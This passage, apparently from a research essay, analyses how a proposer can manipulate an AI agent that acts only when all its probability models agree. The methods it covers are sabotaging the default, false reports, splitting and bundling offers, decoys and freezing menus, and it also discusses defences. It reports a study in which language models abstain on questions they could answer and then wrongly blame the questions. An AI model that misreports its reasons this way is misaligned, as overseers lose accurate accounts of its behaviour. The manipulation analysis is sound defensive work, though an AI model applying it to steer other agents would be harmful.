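An experiment with language models illustrates the limit. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had three copies of a model each represent a group and seek the best payoff for that group. One copy made the only offer, and a single no vote sent everyone to the fallback. Voters approved all 37 offers that beat the fallback for every group and vetoed all 83 that left one group below it. In one game, the fallback gave the second group 42 points and the offer gave it 33, so its representative voted no.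 If the fallback had given that group 32, a representative following the same rule would have approved the same offer, though Ali did not test this.

Suppose damage to the reservoir's gates reduces the value of the old release schedule from (0, 0) to (-5, -5). A loss of $L$ that occurs whether or not there is a flood lowers the default's value by $L$ under every model, so it raises the margin of every offer by $L$:

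| Option | Margin over (0, 0) | Margin over (-5, -5) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| C | -1.6 | 3.4 |

The agent now accepts C, the rental pumps, with a margin of 3.4. The pumps are no better than before, and an agent that could return to the undamaged schedule would still refuse them.

Less damage would have been enough. C is accepted if the loss is more than 1.6 both with and without a flood. If the loss occurs only when there is no flood, it has to exceed about 2.3, and if it occurs only in a flood, about 5.3. Under the model blocking C, the probability of a flood is 0.3, so losses in a flood count for less than losses without one. A saboteur who knows which model is blocking an offer can choose the damage that counts most under that model.

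### How much a proposer can charge

A proposer who has an offer the agent already wants can attach a cost to it, such as a fee. Write $f - c$ for the offer $f$ with a sure cost of $c$ units of utility, which the agent bears whatever happens. The cost lowers the offer's expected value by $c$ under every model, so

$$m(f - c,\, d) = m(f,d) - c.$$

The agent accepts as long as the sure cost $c$ is less than the margin $m(f,d)$. A proposer can therefore attach any cost below 1.6 to A, or any cost below 6.6 after the default has worsened by 5.

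Statisticians who work with sets of probabilities call the margin the lower prevision of the difference between the offer and the default. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2009) explains that, in Peter Walley's theory, the lower prevision of a gamble is the highest price the agent is willing to pay for it. According to *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022), buying a gamble $f$ at price $\mu$ changes the buyer's wealth by $f - \mu$, which is the same subtraction as above.

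Suppose the proposer damages the gates and then offers A at a cost of 6.5. The package is worth between -4.9 and -1.3, depending on the model. The agent takes it because every value in that range is better than the damaged default's -5, though under every model the package is worse than the schedule the agent had before the damage. The guarantee against losing through trades still holds, but only for losses measured from the damaged default.

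The limit applies only to sure costs. A proposer can take more by making the charge depend on the flood. Suppose the proposer charges the agent 9.9 for A if the flood comes and pays it 2.1 if it does not. The agent is left with 0.1 either way, so it accepts even if the default has not been made worse. A proposer who puts the flood probability at 0.45 expects to gain 3.3 from this deal, about twice the largest sure cost. The limit also doesn't cover costs that the agent's utility function ignores. If the function gives no weight to the privacy of the reservoir's data, a proposer can demand all of the data without reducing the margin.

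An agent can sometimes protect itself by keeping its margin private. Lopomo and colleagues study a designer who charges agents for taking part in something valuable without knowing their types. When the types' beliefs overlap enough, the designer can offer only one contract. If the designer also shares a belief with the type that gains least, it can do no better than charge everyone what that type would pay. A supplier in this position, unsure whether the agent's margin is 1.6 or 6.6, would charge 1.6. But a supplier who damaged the gates already knows the margin has risen.

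### Real damage, threats and false reports

When the damage is real, the agent is right that its default is worth -5 and that C is an improvement. The agreement check can reflect the default's lower value, but it makes the same comparison whether a storm or the supplier broke the gates. An operator can also make the default worse without breaking anything, by withdrawing staff or maintenance that it depends on.

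A threat is different because the loss follows only if the agent refuses and the proposer then carries out the threat. Suppose the supplier threatens to cause a loss of 5 unless the agent rents the pumps, and let $t$ be the probability that it would follow through. At a flood probability of 0.3, C passes only if $-1.6 + 5t > 0$, so $t$ must exceed 0.32. The offer is therefore blocked if even one model has a flood probability of 0.3 and a $t$ of 0.32 or less, which means the supplier is probably bluffing. An expected-utility agent with a flood probability of 0.45 would give in once $t$ exceeded 0.08. Unanimity thus makes an agent harder to threaten, but the agent may refuse a supplier who was not bluffing and lose the 5.

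In the Oregon votes, the fallback took effect automatically, so nobody had to decide whether to carry out the threat. Ladha and colleagues noticed that in some districts the number of no votes fell in later ballots even though turnout rose substantially. They took this as a hint that some opponents changed sides as closure approached.

A false report can work without any damage or threat. If the schedule is still worth (0, 0) but every model values it at (-5, -5), the agent will accept C, or A at a cost of 6.5, and end up worse off than if it had refused. Unlike relabelling, the false report identifies the default correctly but misstates its value. The gate cannot detect the error because its only information about the default comes from the models. A model that discounts the report can still block the offer, but none will discount it if they all take the condition of the gates from one sensor.

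Voters in Oregon made a mistake of this kind. State aid averaged 229 dollars per student and counted towards the fallback, but Ladha and colleagues estimated that voters overlooked about 97% of it. If voters had counted the aid, they would have perceived a fallback above the closure threshold in nearly every district. Setters benefited from this mistake whether or not they had encouraged it. A proposer may also gain by informing the other side honestly. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) shows that when the two sides' interests are expected to be far enough apart, a proposer strengthens its position by choosing what the vetoing player can learn.

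### Defences and what they cost

A designer could have the agent compare offers with both the actual default and a protected reference outcome, such as the (0, 0) schedule before any damage. The agent would then refuse C even after the default had fallen to -5, and would pay no more than 1.6 for A, so the supplier would gain nothing by damaging the gates.

The drawback becomes clear when the damage is nobody's fault. Suppose a landslide blocks the gates and a contractor offers A at a cost of 3. The offer is worth between -1.4 and 2.2, at least 3.6 better than the default under every model. The agent refuses it because, under some models, it is worse than a schedule that is no longer possible. An attacker who only wants to do harm could exploit this by breaking the gates, since the agent would then refuse help.

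It seems better to protect the actual fallback where possible. Before 1987, the fallback in Oregon was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" kept it at or above the previous year's spending in cash terms. *The twilight of the setter?* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal) found that this sharply limited setters' ability to use the fallback as a threat. Because the safety net changed what happened after a failed vote, it is better evidence for spare gates or a backup controller than for comparing offers with a lost schedule. With a working backup, the agent has no need to refuse emergency help.

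The backup takes resources to maintain, though, and it preserves whatever was there before. Romer and Rosenthal discussed this trade-off in relation to proposals to make American federal programmes justify their budgets from zero every few years. Supporters wanted to get rid of outdated programmes, but Romer and Rosenthal replied that a fallback of zero could help agencies win larger budgets for any programme that Congress was unwilling to end.

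The agent could also ignore losses that the proposer caused. A supplier who broke the gates would have to beat (0, 0), while a contractor who arrived after a landslide would only have to beat (-5, -5). This removes the reward for sabotage and still lets the agent accept most help, but the agent has to work out who caused each loss. A saboteur can make the offer through a partner. An enemy can also frame an honest contractor, and under a unanimity rule the frame-up may only have to convince one model. If one model blames the contractor and gives a flood probability of 0.3, C has a margin of -1.6 under that model and the agent refuses it. Even when the blame is correct, the saboteur may be the only one with pumps. Refusing may then deter later saboteurs, but it leaves this reservoir at -5.

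A rival offer weakens the proposer's monopoly. Lopomo and colleagues list competition among the known reasons a designer may fail to extract everything. Suppose a second supplier offers B with no cost attached, and the agent uses the default gate and picks the offer with the largest margin. A then wins only if its cost is below 0.8, the difference between the two margins. That difference is the same whether the default is worth 0 or -5, so the first supplier can no longer attach a higher cost to A by making the default worse.

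The rival proposal can come from an existing participant. In the last 60 games that Ali ran, the group at risk always asked for a plan that would benefit all three groups. The proposer offered such a plan in only 6 games, or in 31 when it could see how many groups each plan would help. Putting the requested plan to a vote would have given all three groups a chance to gain in all 60.

Competition works less well under the best-option gate. Because A and B are incomparable, the agent stays at -5 even if both are offered without charges. Under either gate, two apparent rivals may be colluding, and finding a real rival takes time. If only one supplier can reach the dam before the flood, the agent has to accept a charge of up to 6.6 or keep the dam's damaged gates.

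## Choosing the order and packaging of offers

A proposer who can neither rename nor damage the default can still choose when to make each offer and what to put in it. Suppose the reservoir's gates work and the default is again worth (0, 0). One supplier can arrange either option A, the early drawdown worth (10, 2), or option B, the water sale worth (4, 8). If the supplier offers A first, the agent accepts, because A beats the default under every model. A then becomes the default, and the agent stays with it when offered B because the models disagree about switching. If the supplier offers B first, the agent accepts B and stays with it. Both results follow from Bewley's inertia assumption.

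The supplier has decided a question on which the models disagree. The agent is still guaranteed not to end up worse off, since both options are better than the starting default.

Unanimous preference is transitive, so if the agent reaches an option through a chain of accepted offers, it would also have accepted that option directly. But an early offer that slightly improves the agent's default can make it refuse later offers it would otherwise have accepted. Suppose the supplier first offers a contract that pays 1.7 whether or not there is a flood, on condition that the agent does neither A nor B. The agent accepts, and then refuses both A and B, because A is worth between 1.6 and 5.2 and B between 0.8 and 4.4, so each is worth less than 1.7 according to at least one model. A rival who would lose from the drawdown could prevent it this way for 1.7, even if the agent would have gained far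 more from it.

### Splitting and bundling

The agent can sometimes hold several offers at once. Suppose their payoffs simply add up. Let X be worth (6, -5) and Y be worth (-5, 6), and compare them with B and with C, the rental pumps:

| Offer | Payoffs | Value at 0.3 | Value at 0.6 | Margin over default | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (6, -5) | -1.7 | 1.6 | -1.7 | refused |
| Y | (-5, 6) | 2.7 | -0.6 | -0.6 | refused |
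| X and Y | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | passes |
| B | (-4, 8) | 4.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | passes |
| C | (4, -4) | -1.6 | 0.8 | -1.6 | refused |
| B and C | (0, 4) | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | passes |

The agent refuses X and Y separately, although together they bring a sure gain of 1. With the default worth zero, we can write $m(f)$ for the margin of $f$, and for any two offers

$$m(f+g) \geq m(f) + m(g).$$

The margin of a package comes from the model least favourable to the whole package. The separate margins of $f$ and $g$ can come from two different models, so adding them can combine a bad case for $f$ with a bad case for $g$ that cannot both be right. A proposer who splits a package exploits this gap to keep the agent from a gain that all its models predict.

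Bundling works in the other direction, by getting the agent to accept an offer it would otherwise refuse. If a pump supplier who also controls the water sale offered B and then C, the agent would take B and refuse C. If the supplier sells them only as a package, the agent accepts and the supplier rents out the pumps. As before, the agent won't cancel the pumps once it has them. This doesn't obviously harm the agent, since the pumps insure it against the flood losses in B and raise the margin from 0.8 to 1.6. But under the 0.3 model the agent has 2.8 instead of 4.4, and the supplier made that trade-off for it.

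The package has to combine offers that do badly under different models. A and C both pay off in a flood, so together they are worth (14, -6), which has an expected value of exactly zero when the flood probability is 0.3. The agent would refuse the package, and a supplier who insisted on it would lose the sale of A, which the agent would have accepted on its own.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, used a pair of bets like X and Y to argue that a perfectly rational agent always has a single probability for each event. On one bet, the agent loses $10 if a proposition H is true and wins $15 if it is false. The other bet swaps these outcomes. The agent cares only about money, knows that both bets are coming, and learns nothing about H in between. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain, so Elga considers it irrational to refuse both.

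An agent with a single probability $p$ for H never refuses both bets, because at least one always has a positive expected value. The first bet's expected value is $15 - 25p$, which is positive when $p$ is below 0.6, and the second's is $25p - 10$, which is positive when $p$ is above 0.4. If the agent's models instead give H probabilities ranging from 0.1 to 0.8, each bet has a positive expected value under some models and a negative one under others. Elga objects that many rules for such agents permit them to refuse both bets. Bewley's rule with inertia requires them to refuse both when it is applied to one bet at a time.

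One reply is that an agent that turns down the first bet should plan to take the second. Elga answers with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she is offered the second bet after refusing the first, and in the other she was never offered the first. Her beliefs and the consequences of each choice are the same in both, so Elga argues that rationality cannot require her to accept the second bet in one situation and let her refuse it in the other. He makes the same objection to judging whole sequences of choices, and considers a bare rule against breaking plans about as plausible as a superstition.

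This has some force as an argument about perfect rationality. It matters less to someone designing a unanimity-gated agent, which already treats the same pair of outcomes differently depending on which one is the default. The designer mainly needs to know whether planning recovers the sure gain and what new opportunities it gives a proposer.

Under some decision rules, foresight alone is enough to make an agent accept both offers. Elga (2012) conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that a maxmin agent that looks ahead will take both bets. The same reasoning works for X and Y. An agent holding X has a worst case of -1.7, and adding Y raises it to 1, so a maxmin agent holding X would accept Y. Knowing this, it accepts X because the two together give it a sure 1.

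In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler proved that maxmin agents always take at least one of Elga's bets if, among other things, they are certain that they will stay rational and remember their earlier choice. Chandler also showed that the result fails for maximality, which permits any option that no other option beats under every model. In *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, Mahtani (2016) explains that permissive rules can't use this defence because they leave the second choice open, so the agent cannot predict what it will do.

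A unanimity-gated agent can predict its second choice, because it keeps the default when its models disagree, but the prediction doesn't help. Adding Y changes the expected value under each model by the same amount whether or not the agent already holds X, so the agent would refuse Y with or without X. Accepting X would therefore leave it with X alone, which has a lower expected value than the default under the 0.3 model, so it refuses X too.

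To get the sure gain, the agent has to approve both offers together. In *Knightian Decision Theory, Part II. Intertemporal Problems*, Bewley applied the theory to choices over time by comparing whole programmes of action. Accepting both offers gains 1 under every model, so that plan passes the default gate. If the plan then becomes the default, inertia keeps the agent on it. After the agent accepts X, stopping is better under the 0.6 model, because X alone is worth 1.6. But X alone is worth -1.7 under the 0.3 model, so the models disagree about stopping and the agent goes on to accept Y.

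This lets a proposer cheat by promising Y, selling X and then disappearing. Suppose the agent believes Y will follow with probability $q$, whether or not there is a flood. At a flood probability of 0.3, the plan passes only if $-1.7 + 2.7q > 0$, so $q$ must exceed about 0.63. If the agent trusts the proposer more than that, the proposer can still sell it X and never deliver Y. A contract that cancels X unless Y arrives would remove the risk.

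### A proposer who adapts as it goes

A proposer may also choose each offer after seeing how the agent responded to the last. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the work on agenda control mentioned earlier, analyses this case for a group of voters. A single setter makes every proposal over a limited number of rounds. Each proposal that passes becomes the default for the next round, and only the final default takes effect. The voters anticipate what will follow, and the setter can't commit to later proposals.

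The central condition, manipulability, holds if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another policy that both the setter and a majority of voters strictly prefer. When there are finitely many policies and nobody is indifferent between any two, Ali and colleagues prove that manipulability is necessary and sufficient for the setter to get its favourite from any starting default. This result requires the number of rounds to be at least one less than the number of policies.

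Their example has four policies, which the setter ranks w, x, y, z from best to worst. The starting default is z. The first voter ranks them z, w, x, y, the second x, y, z, w, and the third y, z, w, x. Majorities prefer y to z, x to y, and w to x, so the setter proposes y, then x, then w, and gets w. The voters look ahead. In the first round, they know that accepting y will lead to w and rejecting it will lead to x, and two of the three prefer w to x, so y passes. But all three rank w below z, the original default. If the setter had to fix its proposals in advance, it could do no better than x.

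A unanimity requirement prevents this. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the setter's favourite among $x$ itself and all the policies that every voter prefers to $x$. Ali and colleagues extend their result to any voting rule, and in the unanimous case $T$ rounds lead to the policy we get by applying $\varphi$ to the starting default $T$ times. But under unanimity

$$\varphi(\varphi(x)) = \varphi(x).$$

If every voter prefers a policy to $\varphi(x)$, every voter also prefers it to $x$. The setter could therefore have proposed that policy in the first round but chose $\varphi(x)$ instead, so extra rounds gain the setter nothing. The setter can get its favourite policy from every possible default only if all the voters already rank that policy first.

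In the reservoir example, with the models as voters, a proposer who wants the pumps rented therefore can't get C alone from (0, 0), however many rounds it has. It can still choose between A and B in a single round. Bundling also remains useful, because it adds packages to the options that every model prefers to the default.

A designer who wants fewer freezes might let the agent act when nearly all its models agree, but that could remove much of this protection. Ali and colleagues show that a setter who can shift benefits freely between voters and needs $q$ of $n$ votes, with $q$ less than $n$, gets its favourite policy within $n/(n-q)$ rounds, rounded up. With ten voters and a threshold of nine, this takes at most ten rounds.

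It is unclear how often a proposer could do this to an agent's models. The proposer would have to use bets to shift expected value between the models, and the reservoir has too few possible outcomes for that. When the only outcomes are flood and no flood, any change that raises expected value under a majority of an odd number of models also raises it under the median model, so a series of such changes can't leave that model's expected value lower than it began. This limit can disappear if the agent manages several rivers that can flood separately.

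### What the agent can do

The obvious remedy is for the agent to collect offers until a fixed date and then consider them together, so that their order before that date no longer matters. With A and B both available, it could toss a coin between them, which is worth 3 under every model, and it would have no reason to accept the flat 1.7. Under the best-option gate, though, it might freeze. A proposer could respond by holding B back until after the date, or by making A expire before it. The agent also can't wait for offers it has no way to foresee. Hammond's *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (2026) studies decision problems that grow over time in ways nobody can model in full detail. In the reservoir case, the flood may also come while the agent is waiting.

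The agent could also assemble packages itself. If it keeps a list of refused offers that are still open, it will notice when Y arrives that X and Y together pass. This seems to be the best defence against splitting, because it recovers the sure gain without weakening the gate. The proposer can get around it by letting X expire before offering Y. The number of possible packages also doubles with each new offer, so thirty offers make more than a billion. So someone has to decide which decisions are related, and that person can keep X and Y apart by putting them in different categories. Assembling packages also doesn't help against a supplier who refuses to sell B without C.

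A fixed tie-break can remove the order effect between A and B if the agent also applies it to options it has already accepted. For example, if the agent always moves to the available option with the largest margin over its original default, it ends with A in either order. But the agent then sometimes gives up B for A even though B is better under the 0.3 model, so only the original default remains protected.

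A proposer who knows the tie-break can also design offers to win it. The flat contract has a margin of 1.7, so it displaces A whether it comes first or last. A tie-break that uses a single flood probability of 0.45 would keep A, but the operator chooses that probability, and a slightly lower one makes the agent choose B.

Finally, the agent could remember offers that have expired. One such rule forbids any course of action that is worse under every model than one the agent knew it could have taken earlier. This stops an agent that measures everything against its original default from trading A+ (the improved version of A) for B and then B for ordinary A. The order in which A and B are offered can still steer the agent, because neither beats the other under every model.

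This kind of memory can override the gate when the offers are X and Y. Suppose the agent knew both offers were coming but missed the deadline for X. If it now refuses Y, it ends with (0, 0), which is worse under every model than the sure 1 it could have had. The memory rule therefore requires it to accept Y, even though Y alone is worth -0.6 under the 0.6 model and so the default gate would have refused it. The agent can satisfy both the gate and the memory rule only by accepting X in time. Anyone who can insert a false record of a missed X into the agent's memory can therefore get it to accept Y.

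## Adding options so that the agent cannot choose

When all the offers are on the menu at once, their order no longer matters, but someone can still influence the agent by adding offers. Suppose the menu contains the default (0, 0) and option A (the early drawdown). Adding option B (the water sale) freezes an agent with the best-option gate. An agent with the default gate still acts, but someone can manipulate how it breaks the tie between A and B.

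### What an added option can do

Under the best-option gate, an option $g$ blocks $f$ if at least one model ranks $g$ at least as high as $f$, that is, if $m(f,g) \leq 0$. The table shows the effect of adding one option to a menu of the default and A. The last two columns use the default gate; one breaks ties by the largest margin and the other by a single flood probability of 0.45.

| Added option | Payoffs | Value at 0.3 | Value at 0.6 | Best-option gate | Largest margin | Probability 0.45 |
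|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | A | A | A |
| B | (-4, 8) | 4.4 | 0.8 | freeze | A | A |
| Flat payment | (1.7, 1.7) | 1.7 | 1.7 | freeze | flat payment | A |
| Large water sale | (-9, 14) | 7.1 | 0.2 | freeze | A | large water sale |
| Reckless water sale | (-20, 12) | 2.4 | -7.2 | freeze | A | A |

The reckless sale blocks A even though the agent would refuse the sale if it were the only offer. A rival used the flat payment earlier to prevent the drawdown, at a cost of 1.7. When the agent uses the best-option gate, the rival only has to offer the payment, because the agent accepts neither offer and the rival pays nothing.

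Added options can freeze an agent that uses the best-option gate, but they can't steer it to something worse. If the agent would have taken A and instead takes a new option, every model must rank the new option above A. Withdrawing options, however, can steer the agent. When A and B have frozen it, someone who can withdraw one of them can make it take the other.

Under the default gate, by contrast, added options can steer the agent, but they cannot freeze it while A is available. If the tie-break gives each option a fixed score, as both tie-breaks in the table do, the agent either keeps its earlier choice or moves to the new option. Someone who wants to redirect it therefore has to add an option it will take.

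This protection disappears if an option's score depends on what else is on the menu. Suppose the agent minimises regret, the largest amount by which an option falls short of the best available option under any model. With only A and B on the menu, A's regret is 2.8 and B's is 4.4, so the agent takes A. Adding the large water sale raises A's regret to 5.5 and leaves B's at 4.4. The large sale has a regret of 5, so adding it makes the agent switch from A to B, even though the agent doesn't take the sale.

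### Gerasimou's models of deferral

Economists have studied similar behaviour in people. Gerasimou (2016), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, repeats a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, and left with neither. He would have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop.

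Gerasimou's model of maximally dominant choice is close to the best-option gate. From a menu $M$, the agent chooses from the set

$$C(M) = \{f \in M : f \succsim g \text{ for every } g \in M\},$$

where $f \succsim g$ means that the agent finds $f$ at least as good as $g$. If the set is empty, the agent defers, which means that it chooses nothing. The main difference from the best-option gate is that deferring is not itself an option on the menu.

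A standard consistency test for rational choice requires that if someone chooses $x$ when $y$ is available, they never choose $y$ when $x$ is available. An agent that takes A over the default, but keeps the default once B is added, fails this test. Gerasimou applies the test only when the agent actively chooses something, and the model then always passes. This is a reasonable way to study preferences, but the freeze can still do harm.

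Gerasimou also models two other reasons an agent might defer, which are that none of the options is good enough or that the menu is too complex. The three models differ in what can end the deferral. Removing options never helps if none is good enough, and adding options never helps if the menu is too complex. If the agent can't compare its options, removing one may help, and so may adding one that beats all the others. An operator who suspects that B caused a freeze can run the decision again without B. If the agent then acts, the freeze was not caused by a lack of good enough options, although it might have been caused by complexity.

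### How a decoy tips the choice

In *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Behavioral Model*, Gerasimou (2015) derives three effects from one incomplete preference relation. People sometimes choose nothing (deferral), favour an option when a slightly worse version of it is available (the attraction effect), and tend to keep what they have (status quo bias).

The model distinguishes two kinds of decision. Someone with an insurance policy who is offered others can keep the policy, which is an option like the rest. Someone without insurance can only decline them all. Write $f \succ g$ when the agent prefers $f$ to $g$, which for the reservoir agent means that every model does. When there is no specific default, the agent chooses from

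$$C(M) = \{f \in M : \text{no } g \in M \text{ has } g \succ f, \text{ and } f \succ h \text{ for some } h \in M\},$$

and defers if this set is empty. So an option has to beat something on the menu, and nothing may beat it. When there is a specific default $d$, the agent chooses from

$$C(M,d) = \{f \in M : \text{no } g \in M \text{ has } g \succ f, \text{ and } f \succ d\},$$

and keeps $d$ if this set is empty. Now the option has to beat the default itself.

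Suppose an operator asks the reservoir agent to choose between only A and B, and lets it return no answer. Neither option beats the other, so the agent defers. Someone then adds a decoy, a worse version of B worth (-5, 7). The decoy is worth 3.4 at a flood probability of 0.3 and -0.2 at 0.6, exactly 1 less than B under every model. A doesn't beat the decoy, because A is worth only 1.6 at 0.3. The agent now chooses B, because B beats the decoy and nothing beats B, while A still beats nothing.

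A worse version of A, such as (9, -3), would have led the agent to choose A. With both decoys present, the rule permits either A or B. A decoy can also arise by accident. Option C, the rental pumps, is worse than A under every model, but it ties with B at a flood probability of 0.6. Adding C therefore leads the agent to choose A, even if the supplier only wanted to rent out pumps.

If the menu has (0, 0) as its default, the decoy (-5, 7) has no effect, because A and B both beat the default and the rule permits both. The rule also produces the status quo bias. If A is the default, the agent keeps it because B does not beat A.

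*Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou 2012), an earlier version, includes a variant for agents that have to choose. If no option on the menu beats another, the agent may choose any of them; otherwise the same test applies. An agent that could have chosen either A or B must then choose B once the decoy is added. An agent that only requires that nothing beats its choice is immune, since it may still choose either A or B.

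Under maximally dominant choice, each new option that the agent can't compare with the others makes a freeze more likely, whereas under the partial-dominance rule, adding one slightly worse copy of any unbeaten option is enough to end a freeze, however long the menu. Gerasimou offers partial dominance as a description of how people choose. There is little reason to design an agent this way, because B beating (-5, 7) is no evidence that B is better than A.

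### Whether people behave this way

The idea that conflict between options causes deferral owes much to *Choice Under Conflict* (Tversky and Shafir, 1992). In several studies, Tversky and Shafir found that enlarging or improving a set of offers could make people more likely to put off a decision, look for other options or take the default. People deferred more when two options involved a trade-off than when they had only one option, or two with one clearly better. Later studies extended the finding to other settings. *The Decision-Conflict Logit* (Gerasimou, 2020) discusses one in which doctors who would have prescribed a drug when it was the only one available prescribed nothing when there was a second.

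That paper gives a probabilistic model of the effect. Each option $f$ has a positive weight $w(f)$, and the probability of choosing nothing is

$$\frac{D(M)}{D(M) + \sum_{f \in M} w(f)},$$

where $D(M)$ can be read as the difficulty of choosing from the menu. In the standard version $D$ is a constant, so every added option makes deferral less likely. If $D$ depends on the menu, an option that makes the choice much harder can raise the probability of deferral.

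The evidence is weaker than it once looked. Gerasimou noted in 2015 that most of it came from hypothetical questionnaires, with deferral rates of 20% to 45%. In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023) re-examined the published data and ran 40 direct and conceptual replications with 26,703 participants. They concluded that the results cast doubt on whether the earlier findings replicate. The doubts apply to both of Tversky and Shafir's comparisons, freezing people with a second good option and unfreezing them with a worse one.

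People may still have incomplete preferences. In an experiment by Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, where some participants could defer choosing, a model of dominant choice with incomplete preferences explained behaviour better than standard rational choice did. *Choice Overload and Asymmetric Regret* (2013) offers another possible explanation, showing that larger menus can push people towards the default if they anticipate regretting an active choice but never consider regretting the default.

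The replications suggest that human behaviour is a poor guide to how often added options would freeze a system without a unanimity rule.

### An extra answer for language models

A language model can also stop answering when someone adds an option. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this abstention inflation. In the current version, the main tests use DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Each model judged whether conclusions followed from given statements, on 500 questions from each of two logic datasets. Every question had a definite answer, true or false. The models answered each question once with only those two choices and once with "Unknown" as a third.

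Adding "Unknown" as an option lowered average accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Accuracy fell most for GPT-5.4-nano on the harder dataset, from 61.9% to 23.2%, and least for Gemini on the easier one, from 88.0% to 79.2%. On four-option questions about science, medicine, logic and general knowledge, adding "Unknown" lowered average accuracy by only 1.2 points.

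The word used for abstaining hardly mattered. When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", abstention rates stayed within 6.2 points of the original. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

To check whether the models could have answered, Ling and colleagues removed the extra choice and asked the same questions again. The models got about 66% right, when guessing would have given 50%. If they knew a share $\alpha$ of the answers and guessed the rest, then

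$$\alpha + \frac{1-\alpha}{2} = 0.66,$$

so $\alpha$ is about 0.32. On this estimate, the models abstained on roughly a third of these questions despite knowing the answer. Yet when asked why they had abstained, they blamed the question as unanswerable in at least 94.6% of cases.

The "Unknown" option was also useful. On separate questions where it was the correct answer, the models chose it 85.1% of the time, and without it they would have to invent answers. Abstention inflation was much weaker in larger models. In the Gemma 4 family, instruction tuning raised abstention in the two smallest models but made little difference in the two largest.

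The study does not establish why true/false questions are so vulnerable. Replacing "true" and "false" with lettered answers changed little, so the format is probably not the cause. But all the true/false questions came from datasets in which "unknown" is a standard label, and a model might treat any third choice as that label. The effect could therefore come from the type of problem rather than the number of answers.

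This mechanism also differs from the reservoir agent's freeze, because the added choice is a way to abstain rather than a rival like B. If the designer of a unanimity-gated agent uses language models as the judges and counts "Unknown" as a veto, whoever writes the list of answers could freeze the agent without changing the offers or the evidence.

### Defences

One defence is to screen out any option that every model ranks below the same other option. This removes the decoy (-5, 7), because B beats it. But none of the remaining options beats another, so under partial dominance the agent can act only if a single option is left, and that option must beat everything else. Screening therefore makes partial dominance equivalent to the best-option gate, so the decoy no longer steers the agent, but A and B freeze it again. Screening doesn't help an agent that already uses the best-option gate, since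 an option that beats all the remaining ones also beats everything they beat. It also doesn't stop the large water sale from changing the agent's regrets, because no other option beats that sale under every model.

A more useful approach is to drop the options that fail the default gate before applying the best-option gate. This removes the reckless sale, so A passes. The agent loses little, although it may take A when one model prefers the reckless sale. However, B, the flat payment and the large sale can each still block A because they all beat the default.

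The operator could instead limit who may add options. This works against outsiders, but it can also exclude honest suppliers whose competing offers keep prices down, and the operator can still add or remove any option. An agent that makes its own plans can even block itself by thinking of a new option. For example, a coin toss between A and B is worth 3 under every model, which is more than A under the 0.3 model and less than A under the 0.6 model. Under the best-option gate, considering the coin toss gives the agent another reason not to take A.

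The most effective protection against freezing is a preset choice, which is the default gate with a tie-break score fixed in advance. The agent acts whenever an option passes the gate, and an offer it doesn't take can't change its choice. Gerasimou's 2015 paper discusses a model with a similar structure by the economists Masatlioglu and Ok.

Without the best-option gate, the agent can take an action that some model ranks below another available one. If it picks A over B, for example, it does 2.8 worse under the 0.3 model. An attacker can also design an offer that scores well and barely passes. With a preset flood probability of 0.45, the large water sale scores 3.65 and A scores 3.4, so the agent takes the sale, although its margin is only 0.2. The sale is worse than doing nothing if the true flood probability is above about 0.61, just outside the range in the model set, while A is worse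 than doing nothing only if the probability is below about 0.17. Scoring by margin would avoid this trap but leave the agent open to the flat payment.

The preset choice may also hide the models' disagreement about which offer is better from the operator, whereas a freeze would alert them to it.

A time limit could preserve some of that warning. In an extension of maximally dominant choice, Gerasimou lets the agent defer in the first period and then narrow its beliefs to a single distribution in the second. If the agent used that distribution for every decision, it would lose the veto and might accept C. The designer could prevent this by having the agent use the distribution only to choose among options that beat the default under every model. An added option would then delay the agent instead of stopping it, giving the operator time to inspect the menu. In the reservoir case, the delay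 would still do harm if the flood came before the second period.

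## True information that makes the models disagree

An agent that acts only when all its models agree relies on evidence to bring them into agreement. But evidence can also make them disagree, sometimes whatever the result. Someone can then freeze the agent by telling it something true, even without controlling its default or its menu.

### A coin and a flood

Suppose someone offers the reservoir agent a bet on a fair coin that pays 5 on heads and costs 4 on tails. In every model, the coin is fair and independent of the flood, so the bet has an expected value of 0.5 and the agent would accept it.

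The storm has already broken upstream, so it is settled whether a flood will come, but the agent doesn't know. Before it answers, a witness who has seen both the coin and the upper river truthfully reports whether they "matched", meaning heads with a flood or tails without one. A model with a flood probability of $p$ gives a match a probability of 0.5, and

$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{0.5\,p}{0.5} = p, \qquad P(\text{heads} \mid \text{no match}) = 1-p.$$

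The models' flood probabilities range from 0.3 to 0.6. Before the agent learned whether there was a match, every model put the chance of heads at exactly 0.5. After a match, the chance of heads ranges from 0.3 to 0.6 across the models, and the bet is worth between -1.3 and 1.4. After no match, the chance ranges from 0.4 to 0.7, and the bet is worth between -0.4 and 2.3. Both ranges of value include losses, so the agent refuses the bet either way.

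The 0.3 model blocks the bet after a match, and the 0.6 model blocks it after no match. No model would block it in both cases. The report also doesn't change the flood probability, so options A (the early drawdown) and B (the water sale) keep their margins. It does change the bet, which after a match pays 5 in a flood and loses 4 without one, making it a slightly better version of option C, the rental pumps.

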